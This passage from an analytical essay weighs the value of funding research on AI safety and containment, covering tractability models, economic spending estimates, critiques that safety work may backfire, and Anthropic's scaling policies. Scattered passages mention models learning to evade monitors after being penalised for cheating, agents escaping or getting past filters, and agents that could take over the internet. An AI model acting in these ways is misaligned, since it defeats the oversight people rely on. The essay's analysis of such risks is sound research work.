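His example is fusion. He supposes that it would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have put in 100 times today's effort. For a quick estimate, he divides by one year's spending, $5 billion, instead of the total so far. An extra dollar is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22. If fusion were 100 times harder, so that the same 50% chance took 10,000 times today's effort, the dollar would still be worth $11. If the chance of success were 100 times lower, at 0.5%, it would be worth 22 cents. The estimate is therefore much more sensitive to mistakes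 about the chance of success than to mistakes about the difficulty.

So knowing whether control is possible matters much more to a funder than knowing how hard it is. Cotton-Barratt gives perpetual motion as a case where *s* is so small that research is worthless. He adds that a problem can be soluble in principle but far out of reach, like sending people to other stars, and that in such cases it is a mistake to spread probability evenly. A funder who thought containing a superintelligence was like interstellar travel should therefore spend as little on it as one who thought it was like perpetual motion.

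### What doubling the effort buys

A malaria vaccine that arrives a year late still saves lives in every later year. A way of controlling superintelligence may be useless if it arrives a year after the superintelligence. With a deadline, research is valuable because it raises the chance of a solution in time. If total effort by the deadline would be *z*₀ without the extra funding and *z*₁ with it, the added chance is

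*s* × ln(*z*₁/*z*₀) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose again that *x* is 1 and *y* is 1,000, and that a funder can double total effort from 10 to 20. Since ln 2 / ln 1,000 is about 0.1, the chance of a solution in time rises by 10 percentage points if the problem is certainly solvable. It rises by 5 points if the chance that the problem is solvable is 50%, and by 0.1 points if that chance is 1%.

An early deadline makes each unit of effort more valuable, because people will have done less by then. If the problem is certainly soluble, the eleventh unit adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of solving it, and the hundred-and-first adds only 0.14. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this to compare preparing for advanced AI within twenty years with preparing for it later. His colleagues' median estimates were that the early case was about a fifth as likely but would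 receive only a tenth as much work. After allowing for better knowledge of what the early case would need, he found that extra work on it was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work in future, extra work on the later case was more valuable.

Relying on a single best guess for the difficulty can make a funder give up too early or believe that one final effort will decide the outcome. In the example, when we account for uncertainty about the difficulty, each doubling adds 10 points to the chance of success. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 32 units. A funder who treated 32 as the true figure would conclude that going from 10 units to 20 is useless, and that going from 20 to 40 turns certain failure into certain success.

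Failure so far is also evidence, but it affects the value of research less than one might expect. Suppose a funder initially gave the problem a 50% chance of being soluble, and ten units of effort have not solved it. That chance falls to 40%. Yet doubling the total effort now adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a solution, instead of the 5 estimated at the start, because failure has ruled out the cases where the first ten units would have been enough. In this model, the decades of failure that *The Control Problem* cites make it less likely that the problem is soluble, but they do not by themselves justify spending less on research.

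### How much probability lies in the middle?

In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the funding dilemma is the claim that either *D* is smaller than the effort people would make anyway, or no amount of effort is enough. In the coin-flip example, before anyone learns whether the first ten units have succeeded, there is a 17% chance that they are enough, a 50% chance that no amount is, and a 33% chance that the problem is soluble but needs more work. The dilemma holds only if that 33% is instead close to zero.

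The dilemma does expose a real mistake, multiplying averages. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe without research or doomed whatever anyone does. Research is then worth nothing, because the problem gets solved only in the case where nobody needed it. But on average half of everything is at stake and the problem gets solved half the time, so multiplying the averages would value research at a quarter of everything. A funder has to estimate the chance that the problem is both dangerous and soluble.

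Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale for the difficulty of alignment that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs. NP (an unsolved problem in the theory of computation), to impossible. The scale matters for containment because people who could align a superintelligence would not have to contain it. Anyone who argues that safety research is futile must therefore rule out alignment as well as containment.

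In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Olah's colleague Evan Hubinger gives substantial probability to the Apollo level of difficulty. He is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P vs. NP, though he thinks it could come close. He considers most current models pretty well aligned, but says this is little evidence about the hard part, because people can still read and judge what these models do. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that training models to pursue results in the world over long periods would make them catastrophically misaligned. He still considers this the most worrying route to misalignment, and says developers have hardly begun that kind of training.

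*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tries to put numbers on Olah's scale using rough estimates from language models. It puts steam-engine safety at 15,000–30,000 person-years of work, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.5 million. AI safety has had 3,600–27,000, with a middle figure of about 10,000, and the author guesses that the work is 10–20% done. Taken literally, that means a total of 50,000–100,000 person-years, so another 10,000 would achieve nothing by themselves. But if the difficulty could lie anywhere from today's total up to Apollo's, doubling the effort adds 12 percentage points to the chance of finding a solution, assuming one exists. If the upper limit is a hundred times Apollo's total, doubling still adds almost 7. Both gains must be multiplied by the chance that a solution exists.

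These are guesses from a self-selected group. Someone who finds alignment trivial or hopeless is unlikely to make a career of it, so alignment researchers probably overestimate the chance that it is somewhere in between. Still, their estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the dilemma to hold. Even the optimistic researchers leave room for research to help. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Dalrymple, who finds current models more aligned than he had expected, puts the lower end of his range for existential risk from AI at 5%. The same article quotes Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, as saying that people are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman.

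### Lowering the risk without removing it

Work on Cotton-Barratt's single problem produces no benefit until somebody solves it, but work on containment can reduce risk before containment is fully solved. Suppose a contained system has a 2% chance each year of failing disastrously, and better monitoring cuts this to 1%. Over ten years, the total risk falls from 18% to under 10%. A funder who was certain that total containment is impossible would have the same reason to fund the monitoring.

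Containment research is also a collection of separate problems, such as sealing test environments, noticing intruders and verifying the software through which an agent acts. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a field with 100 problems of equal value, where the easiest takes 1 unit of effort and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. If researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems, they solve 16 with 200 units, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. The field as a whole makes fairly steady progress, even though each problem is all-or-nothing.

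He excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Control of superintelligence might be such a field, since Hubinger thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. If so, smaller solutions would protect people from weaker systems for some years but would not add up to a solution for stronger ones.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives a rough idea of how much partial protection might matter. It models a developer that divides its computing power between building stronger models, making them safer and serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Customers lose services equal to 11.5% of what they would have received during the eighteen months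 in which AI overtakes the best human experts. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures only illustrate what those judgments imply. But they describe a possibility the dilemma leaves out, in which research removes about a third to nearly half of the danger and a lot of danger remains.

### Putting a price on the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. This calculation counts only people alive today.

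Safety research can be worth a lot even if control is unlikely to be both necessary and possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is both, and that doubling the research effort would succeed in a tenth of those cases. The chance of human extinction would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which on Jones's valuation is worth $10,000 to each American, or about an eighth of a year's GDP per person. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the cost of the whole Apollo programme at about $200 billion in today's money, which is less than a hundredth of a year's US GDP.

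Jones then asks how much a country should spend each year until the danger arrives. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows the best level of spending in his model and how changing one assumption at a time affects it.

| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
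|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The risk is 0.5% to begin with | 8.3% | 0.39% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33% of the runs it was zero. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, explains that in those runs the risk is negligible or efforts to reduce it are ineffective. These two cases make up a third of the runs, whereas the funding dilemma treats them as the only possibilities. The proportion depends on the ranges Jones chose, which he did not estimate from data.

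The percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, and in the baseline it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values removing a full point of risk, ten years ahead, at about 1.2 years' GDP, so a third of a point is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP. The model seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. If it counted the cost of all ten years, even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the baseline, so the best level of spending would be zero.

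Safety research could still be a good investment, because the result depends heavily on how much risk the spending removes. In the baseline, spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth roughly $9 trillion. If an effort the size of Apollo could achieve the same reduction, it would be worth more than 45 times its cost. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer to the truth. Jones's case for spending more than we do today is therefore strong if current research is cheap and useful, but his model cannot show that it is.

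Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call present underinvestment in safety "colossal", because spending is close to zero per cent of world GDP. To estimate what society should pay, they compare a risky future with one in which a fixed share of consumption buys complete safety. Most people would accept that trade, but nobody can now guarantee complete safety. Low spending is a mistake only to the extent that spending more would lower the risk.

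### What is it worth to know the answer?

Some research is valuable because it helps people decide whether to build a system at all. Suppose that building a superintelligence is worth +100 if people can contain it and −1,000 if they can't, and that waiting is worth 0. These numbers are invented, but they fit the common view that the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Someone who has to choose without knowing more should build it only if the chance that containment works is above 10 in 11, or about 91%.

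At even odds, that person waits and gets 0. If they could first learn whether containment works, they would build in the half of cases where it does and wait in the other half, for an average of 50, so knowing is worth 50. At odds of 10 to 1 in favour of containment, building and waiting are equally good for someone who doesn't know, and knowing is worth about 91, the maximum. If containment is 99.9% likely to work, the person would build anyway, and knowing is worth 1, because it prevents a loss of 1,000 in one case out of a thousand.

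No study would show for certain whether containment is possible, so the table gives the value of studies that reach the right answer 95% or 90% of the time, as well as the value of perfect knowledge.

| Chance that containment works | Perfect knowledge | 95% reliable study | 90% reliable study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 91% (10 to 1) | 91 | 82 | 73 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the person thinks containment is as likely to be possible as not, the 90% study is worthless, because even a favorable result would leave a 10% chance of disaster, too high a risk to build. If the person is already 99.9% sure that containment is possible, an unfavorable result from either study would probably be a false alarm, and the person would build anyway. Evidence is worth most to people who are close to changing their minds, and it must be more reliable when they have more to lose.

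Growiec and Prettner's limits are much lower than 91%. With optimistic assumptions about growth, they find that people should build transformative AI only if the chance that it escapes correction and causes extinction fifty years later is below 1.2%. If extinction would follow immediately, the limit is 0.28%. With limits this low, a study would have to be extremely reliable to justify building, but a much less reliable one could justify waiting.

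Knowing how to build safely can also save money. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay each advance by no more than a year, so that rivals do not get ahead. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it can take up to 30. Without new safety knowledge, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety, this takes about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes. If research is half as productive, it takes more than 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises.

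The regulator has to choose a policy before knowing how productive research will be. A policy that keeps both promises even if research proves fairly weak costs customers 13% of the value of five years' services. That cost would fall to 4.1% if the regulator had good evidence that research is as productive as Gan assumes. In the companion paper, by contrast, Gan finds that a regulator who only sets a fixed share of computing power for safety loses little by committing before the facts are known, unless safety work also speeds up capability. Knowing how productive research is is therefore worth much more to a regulator who has to guarantee a result than to one who only has to set a budget.

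Knowing whether containment is possible is worth nothing if nobody would act on the answer. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, clear evidence that the problem is on the scale of the Apollo program would be a strong reason to raise funding dramatically, and proof of impossibility would make an enforced pause the only rational course. Both claims assume that somebody can respond. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that slowing down would not change what happens. In the invented example, a developer who is sure that a rival will build anyway loses 1,000 if containment fails, whether it builds or waits. It therefore builds whatever the research finds, and the answer is worth nothing to it. If the two developers could make a binding agreement to follow the evidence, the same answer would be worth 50 to each at even odds.

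## Could safety research make the outcome worse?

All these estimates assume that the worst safety research can do is waste money. The philosophers Cappelen, Hawthorne and Dever argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety research may do harm. Other critics say it gives developers an excuse to carry on, or helps them build stronger systems sooner. If any of them is right, *q*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the research, could be lower than *p*, the chance without it.

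### The doomed climber

The three philosophers imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. From four feet she would break a few bones, and from higher up she might die, so it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
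2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead anyone to make a more dangerous scalpel.

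Suppose that AI grows steadily more powerful, so that a failure in year *t* does *t* units of harm. Without safety work, the system fails in year 3 and does 3 units. With safety work, the system has a chance *n* of never failing, and otherwise fails in year 8 and does 8 units. The expected harm with safety work is 8(1 − *n*), which is less than 3 only if *n* is above 5/8, or 62.5%. Safety work can therefore increase expected harm even if failure is not certain. For example, safety work with a 50% chance of preventing failure would raise the expected harm from 3 units to 4.

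The threshold is very sensitive to the other assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing.

| Assumption | Chance of no failure needed for safety work to pay |
|---|---|
| Original example | 62.5% |
| Harm grows with the square of power | 86% |
| Harm is the same whenever the system fails | Anything above zero |
| The safety work also halves the damage of a failure | 25% |
| Each of the five added years brings half a unit of benefit | 31% |
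| Without safety work, the year-3 failure has only a 50% chance of preventing the one in year 8 | 12.5% |

### Must safety be perfect?

Cappelen and Hawthorne use "optimists" for people who reply that failure is avoidable. Optimists have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because the longer the next disaster takes to arrive, the worse it will be. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough. First, safety depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the code and the devices that cut the power. Second, near-perfect safety takes ever finer control, like hitting a smaller and smaller bullseye, while random force is enough to do damage. Third, if AI's own abilities are used for both safety and harm, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and danger will sometimes get ahead.

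These obstacles matter most if the possible harm has no limit. In the example, safety work only has to succeed 62.5% of the time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that bottlenecks limit how reliable any one technique can be, and recommend combining several. If two independent safeguards each have a 60% chance of failing, both fail 36% of the time, just under the 37.5% that the example allows. If a late failure did 100 units of harm instead of 8, safety work would have to succeed 97% of the time, and seven such safeguards would be enough.

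Seven safeguards that always fail together are no better than one. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though with notable differences. One condition is that developers are unwilling to accept a loss of performance. A developer in a hurry might then drop every safeguard that reduces performance.

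Like the yearly risks discussed earlier, the lapse in the fluctuation argument is inevitable only if its chance does not fall, or falls too slowly. In separate work with Simon Goldstein, Cappelen and Hawthorne have challenged the viability of alignment, for instance by arguing that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne). That is a reason to doubt that safety will succeed, but the first premise is true only if failure is certain, or at least much more likely than not.

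### What happens after the first failure

The argument compares only first failures, but others may follow. The philosophers consider a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. The philosophers agree that we should save the village, but deny that AI is like this, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do. A smaller AI disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

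This reply makes Cappelen and Hawthorne's case depend on what people learn from early failures. If the failure in year 3 always prevents the one in year 8, the threshold is 62.5%. If it does so less than 37.5% of the time, safety work is worthwhile even when it only delays the first failure. Cappelen and Hawthorne dismiss the hope that one severe failure would end all climbing as somewhat naive, but their own conclusion depends on a milder failure having much the same effect. The breaches of 2026, which were far too small to count as failures in their sense, led OpenAI to rebuild its test environments, and another agent got past a filter that September. The breaches also show that people can get warnings without waiting for 10,000 deaths.

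The years gained may also be valuable in themselves. The philosophers accept this for aircraft, where maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger planes and worse crashes, but the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the harm. They consider the same calculation too speculative for AI, because a very powerful system could cause new horrors as easily as it cures diseases. Their view is fair if a failure would end humanity, since a few good years would hardly make up for that.

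If extinction is the worst that can happen, though, the potential harm stops growing once systems are able to cause it. After that, delaying a failure adds no harm and may save everyone. The philosophers concede that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only while the potential damage is still rising towards it. But they aren't sure AI has such a maximum, since a system could do worse than kill us all.

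### Handles on the mountain

Safety work can also limit the damage when something goes wrong. The philosophers accept ordinary mitigation, such as antivirals against a known virus, but they doubt that it would do much against a final catastrophe. They point out that throwing a rock into a pond is easy and undoing the ripple is very hard. This is a good objection to plans for cleaning up afterwards, but it applies less well to barriers put up beforehand. For example, the firm's coding agent can't leak the customer database if it has no access to it.

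They also warn that mitigation could make the timing of failures more variable. In the original example, a failure that is certain to happen in year 5 does 5 units of harm. A failure that is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8 also does 5 units on average. If harm instead grows with the square of power, the first failure does 25 units of harm and the second does 34 on average.

Most importantly, they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea even though they let the climber get higher and so fall further, because she can also grab them as she falls. Containment often involves the same tradeoff. In the example, a measure that cuts the damage by more than five-eighths is worthwhile even if failure is certain.

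A reader on the paper's LessWrong page complained that it overlooks the safety measure many pessimists want most, a pause in AI development. A pause would take the climber off the wall. The philosophers do mention that their argument might support a ban on some kinds of AI research. Withholding safety measures is a strange substitute for such a ban, because it relies on an accident that kills at least 10,000 people to persuade everyone else.

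### Does imperfect safety work license building?

In a Scientific American essay, Tamlyn Hunt treats efforts at "safer AI" as permission to keep building. Hunt calls for a global pause on the largest models. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, replied that the real world has no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI improved explosively before anyone had strong solutions, Leike said, "You already know the answer to this question."

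Yampolskiy told Hunt that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to maybe 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. If failure would kill everyone, then on Jones's valuation Yampolskiy's increase is worth about $100,000 to each person alive, while Hunt's is worth about $80,000 to all of humanity combined.

However, Hunt's charge could be right even on Yampolskiy's figures. Let *b* be the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and *s* the chance that people can control it if they do. The chance of catastrophe is then *b*(1 − *s*). If *b* is 80% and *s* is 1%, the chance of catastrophe is 79.2%. Research that raises *s* to 2% lowers that chance to 78.4%. But if the research also reassures developers, so that *b* rises by about 0.8 percentage points, the benefit is cancelled, and any larger rise makes catastrophe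 more likely than it was before the research.

Suppose instead that research raises *s* from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 20%, and even if the research made it certain that the AI would be built, the chance would be only 25%. So Hunt's charge is very strong if control is nearly impossible, but weak if research can make real progress. A funder can't accept it without first judging how tractable the problem is.

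Nobody has measured how much safety research affects *b*. Another reader of the philosophers' paper said that people seem to be rushing in without knowing of any promising alignment methods, which suggests that developers don't need the excuse. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that safety research could either speed up or hold back development. Better safeguards would shorten its pause in training, but without research on safety tests it might not have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

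Something similar can happen with regulation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose system, and specialists who adapt it to particular uses. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can backfire. With the coding agent, for example, a rule that bound only the firm might tempt the agent's developer to leave safety to its customers. In the model, appropriate standards for both parties produce more safety and better performance than no regulation. The model is about rules, not research, but it suggests that half-measures do harm under particular conditions and that a better arrangement can remove those conditions.

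### Does alignment research speed up AI?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then declined further involvement, believes that nearly all the alignment work at leading AI companies also serves their business goals (*Which Future?*, 2026). His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. RLHF gives customers what they want and helps companies avoid embarrassments like Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that quickly learned from its users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. This attracts users and money, which speeds up AI development.

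Nielsen argues that the acceleration is dangerous even if every company keeps control of its own systems. A deep understanding of biology helps people design both treatments and pandemics. Other people can also remove a system's safeguards or build systems without them. One group found it could remove the safeguards from an open language model for a few hundred dollars. Nielsen compares aligning a single system to making matches safe, but societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire codes. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014. He calls the equivalent for AI "external alignment" and says the market supplies far too little of it.

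Nielsen still regards technical alignment as part of the solution, since nobody wants AI systems to go rogue. If a system that escapes control could cause a catastrophe by itself, keeping it under control addresses that danger directly, whatever other people do. An aligned system might also help build the outside defences, or decline to develop technologies that institutions can't handle. Aligned systems can help in these ways only if they come early enough and are strong enough to protect people from other AI systems.

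His own account also suggests that an individual funder does little harm. If companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models polite and obedient, they will do so without charitable money, and a charity that funds more of the same work adds little to either the speed of AI progress or its safety. That is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it is a weaker objection than the claim that the grant makes catastrophe more likely.

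Some critics would stop most current safety research. They argue that fixing the obvious faults in today's systems will leave only the ones nobody can understand or foresee. But hidden faults can exist alongside obvious ones, and leaving the obvious faults unfixed doesn't reveal the hidden ones. The worry is well founded where a model learns to hide its faults from the attempt to fix them, as when developers penalise it for cheating and it learns to evade the monitor. The remedy in those cases is to change the training method.

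### How much capability has safety work added?

RLHF is the clearest case of safety research that improved a product. Dung and Mai explain that after initial training, a model often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly, and that RLHF makes it more usable. RLHF is now standard in many language models. But they say that most of a model's capabilities come from the initial training, and that the alignment stage mainly draws them out. RLHF therefore probably did more for the popularity of AI than for its underlying ability. Popularity brings investment, which pays for more capable models, so this point only partly answers Nielsen.

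A rough calculation suggests a limit on how much safety research could directly speed up capability progress. Suppose that ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety, and that both groups would be equally good at capability work. If all the safety researchers switched to capability, its workforce would grow by 10%, and five years of progress would take about four and a half. Safety researchers who advance capability only by accident should usually have a smaller effect. However, averages can mislead, because one unusually useful idea may matter more than everything else the field produces.

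Any acceleration also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers move twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. If each year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a safety project that directly lowers it by half a point is worth doing only if it brings dangerous systems forward by less than six months.

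*Safetywashing* (2024) examined a related problem, that funders may pay for capability work labelled as safety. It compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present a larger model as a safer one, and a higher score on such a benchmark is poor evidence of a contribution to safety. The correlations don't show that safety research made the models more capable, since scores would also rise together if larger models were better at both kinds of test.

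Other safety work makes models less useful. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that training an assistant to be more harmless can make it less helpful, and that safety training by reinforcement learning can make its answers less varied. Researchers often try to reduce such losses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to improve the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. This weakens the competitive pressure to drop safeguards, which Vinge expected to prevail, but it also gives companies a better product to sell.

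*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that researchers report the effect on general capability alongside every safety gain. Readers could then distinguish between two methods that raise a safety score equally when only one also makes the model more capable. The paper also says that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have. Reporting capability effects would identify methods that make a model more capable, but not those that make it easier to sell while leaving the model unchanged.

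### Which research do the charges miss?

*Against racing to AGI* adopts a simple model of AI safety by Carlsmith. In this model, developers push a capability frontier outwards, but people can handle systems safely only within a certain range. Technical safety research extends that range, risk evaluation shows whether the frontier is about to leave it, and restraint keeps the frontier inside it.

The charges apply mainly to research that extends the range. Nielsen's charge applies to training models to follow instructions, because that makes them more attractive to customers. Barriers and monitors add little or nothing to a model's ability, so the complaint about speed mostly doesn't apply to them. They may still lead a developer to train or release a stronger model, as in the example of the climber's chalk, but they can also limit the damage when that model fails. If developers always used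 up the extra safety by building stronger systems, limiting the damage would be the only benefit left.

Risk evaluation is less open to this objection because its results can be a reason to stop. It loses much of its value if nobody will stop whatever it finds, and it could do harm if a badly designed test wrongly showed a dangerous system to be safe. Work that makes restraint easier, such as finding ways to check that rivals are keeping an agreement to pause, lowers *b*, which is the opposite of the effect Hunt fears. Research that might show control to be impossible also lowers *b*.

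Most of the charges also don't apply to defences outside AI systems, such as protection against new pathogens, because these help no matter who builds the dangerous system or how early it arrives. They fit the principle of differential technological development, which is that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that make the world safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the principle to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

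Many projects do more than one of these jobs. If a monitor catches an agent escaping, the developer has a reason to halt training. Once engineers have closed the escape route, the same monitor gives the developer a reason to resume. Whether the monitor slows frontier development or speeds it up depends largely on what the developer has committed to do when an escape is detected.

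## Where should the money go under each answer?

If people cannot control advanced AI, somebody still needs money to establish that, persuade governments of it and check that nobody builds the dangerous systems anyway. A funder's beliefs about containment therefore affect which work it should support more than whether it should support any. Anthropic took a similar view in 2023, when it described what it would do in each of three scenarios.

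### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) separates scenarios by how hard it is to develop advanced AI that poses little risk to people.

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic's safety work would mostly bring useful applications forward, and the company might switch to helping policymakers with problems such as shifts of power between countries.
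- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but enough focused work can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks, look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to other developers.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques fail and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of such systems. If the problem was nearly but not quite hopeless, it might instead support halting AI progress while safety research continued.

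Anthropic wanted its research both to make AI systems safer and to find out how safe they are. New safety techniques matter most in the intermediate scenario, because the optimistic scenario hardly needs them and they fail in the pessimistic one. Better measurement is useful in all three scenarios because it can confirm that a system is safe, show how much risk remains, or convince others that the techniques have failed.

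Anthropic also expects that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour from today's models is weak evidence about which scenario we are in. A useful test would have to detect a difference between the two before then, such as a hidden goal in a model that still behaves well, or safeguards that fail more often as models improve.

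Anthropic had also taken on the job of raising the alarm about its own products. That job has become more awkward now that the company is publicly traded. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a value of $2 trillion that day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A funder who worries about the pessimistic scenario has a good reason to pay people outside the companies to look for signs of it.

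### The pledge to pause

In the same 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made this commitment that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

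Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, some of them useful to a funder. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Faster and more decisive tests would have helped, and research money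 can pay for those.

Research funding would do less to address Anthropic's other reasons, which were that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model's files against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

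Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes any promise to delay depend on competitors. The promises cover models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every rival at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too.

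Under the policy, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It reasons that if careful developers stop alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This may well be right, but it means that Anthropic has promised least when a race would be most dangerous, and that evidence of danger might stop nobody. That makes work that helps rivals stop together more valuable.

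### Pacing the frontier

Less than seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

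He uses "pacing" to mean that developers take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders have time to check the results. Training would continue. He wants every leading company to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wants developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

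Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about capable agents from the weak models of that time. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. That benefit depends on someone funding the work. His argument also weakens one of Anthropic's original reasons for building leading models, which was that safety researchers need to study them. If today's models could keep researchers busy for years, safety research has a less urgent need for stronger ones.

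Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down and matched the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The article also reports that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. He later took OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

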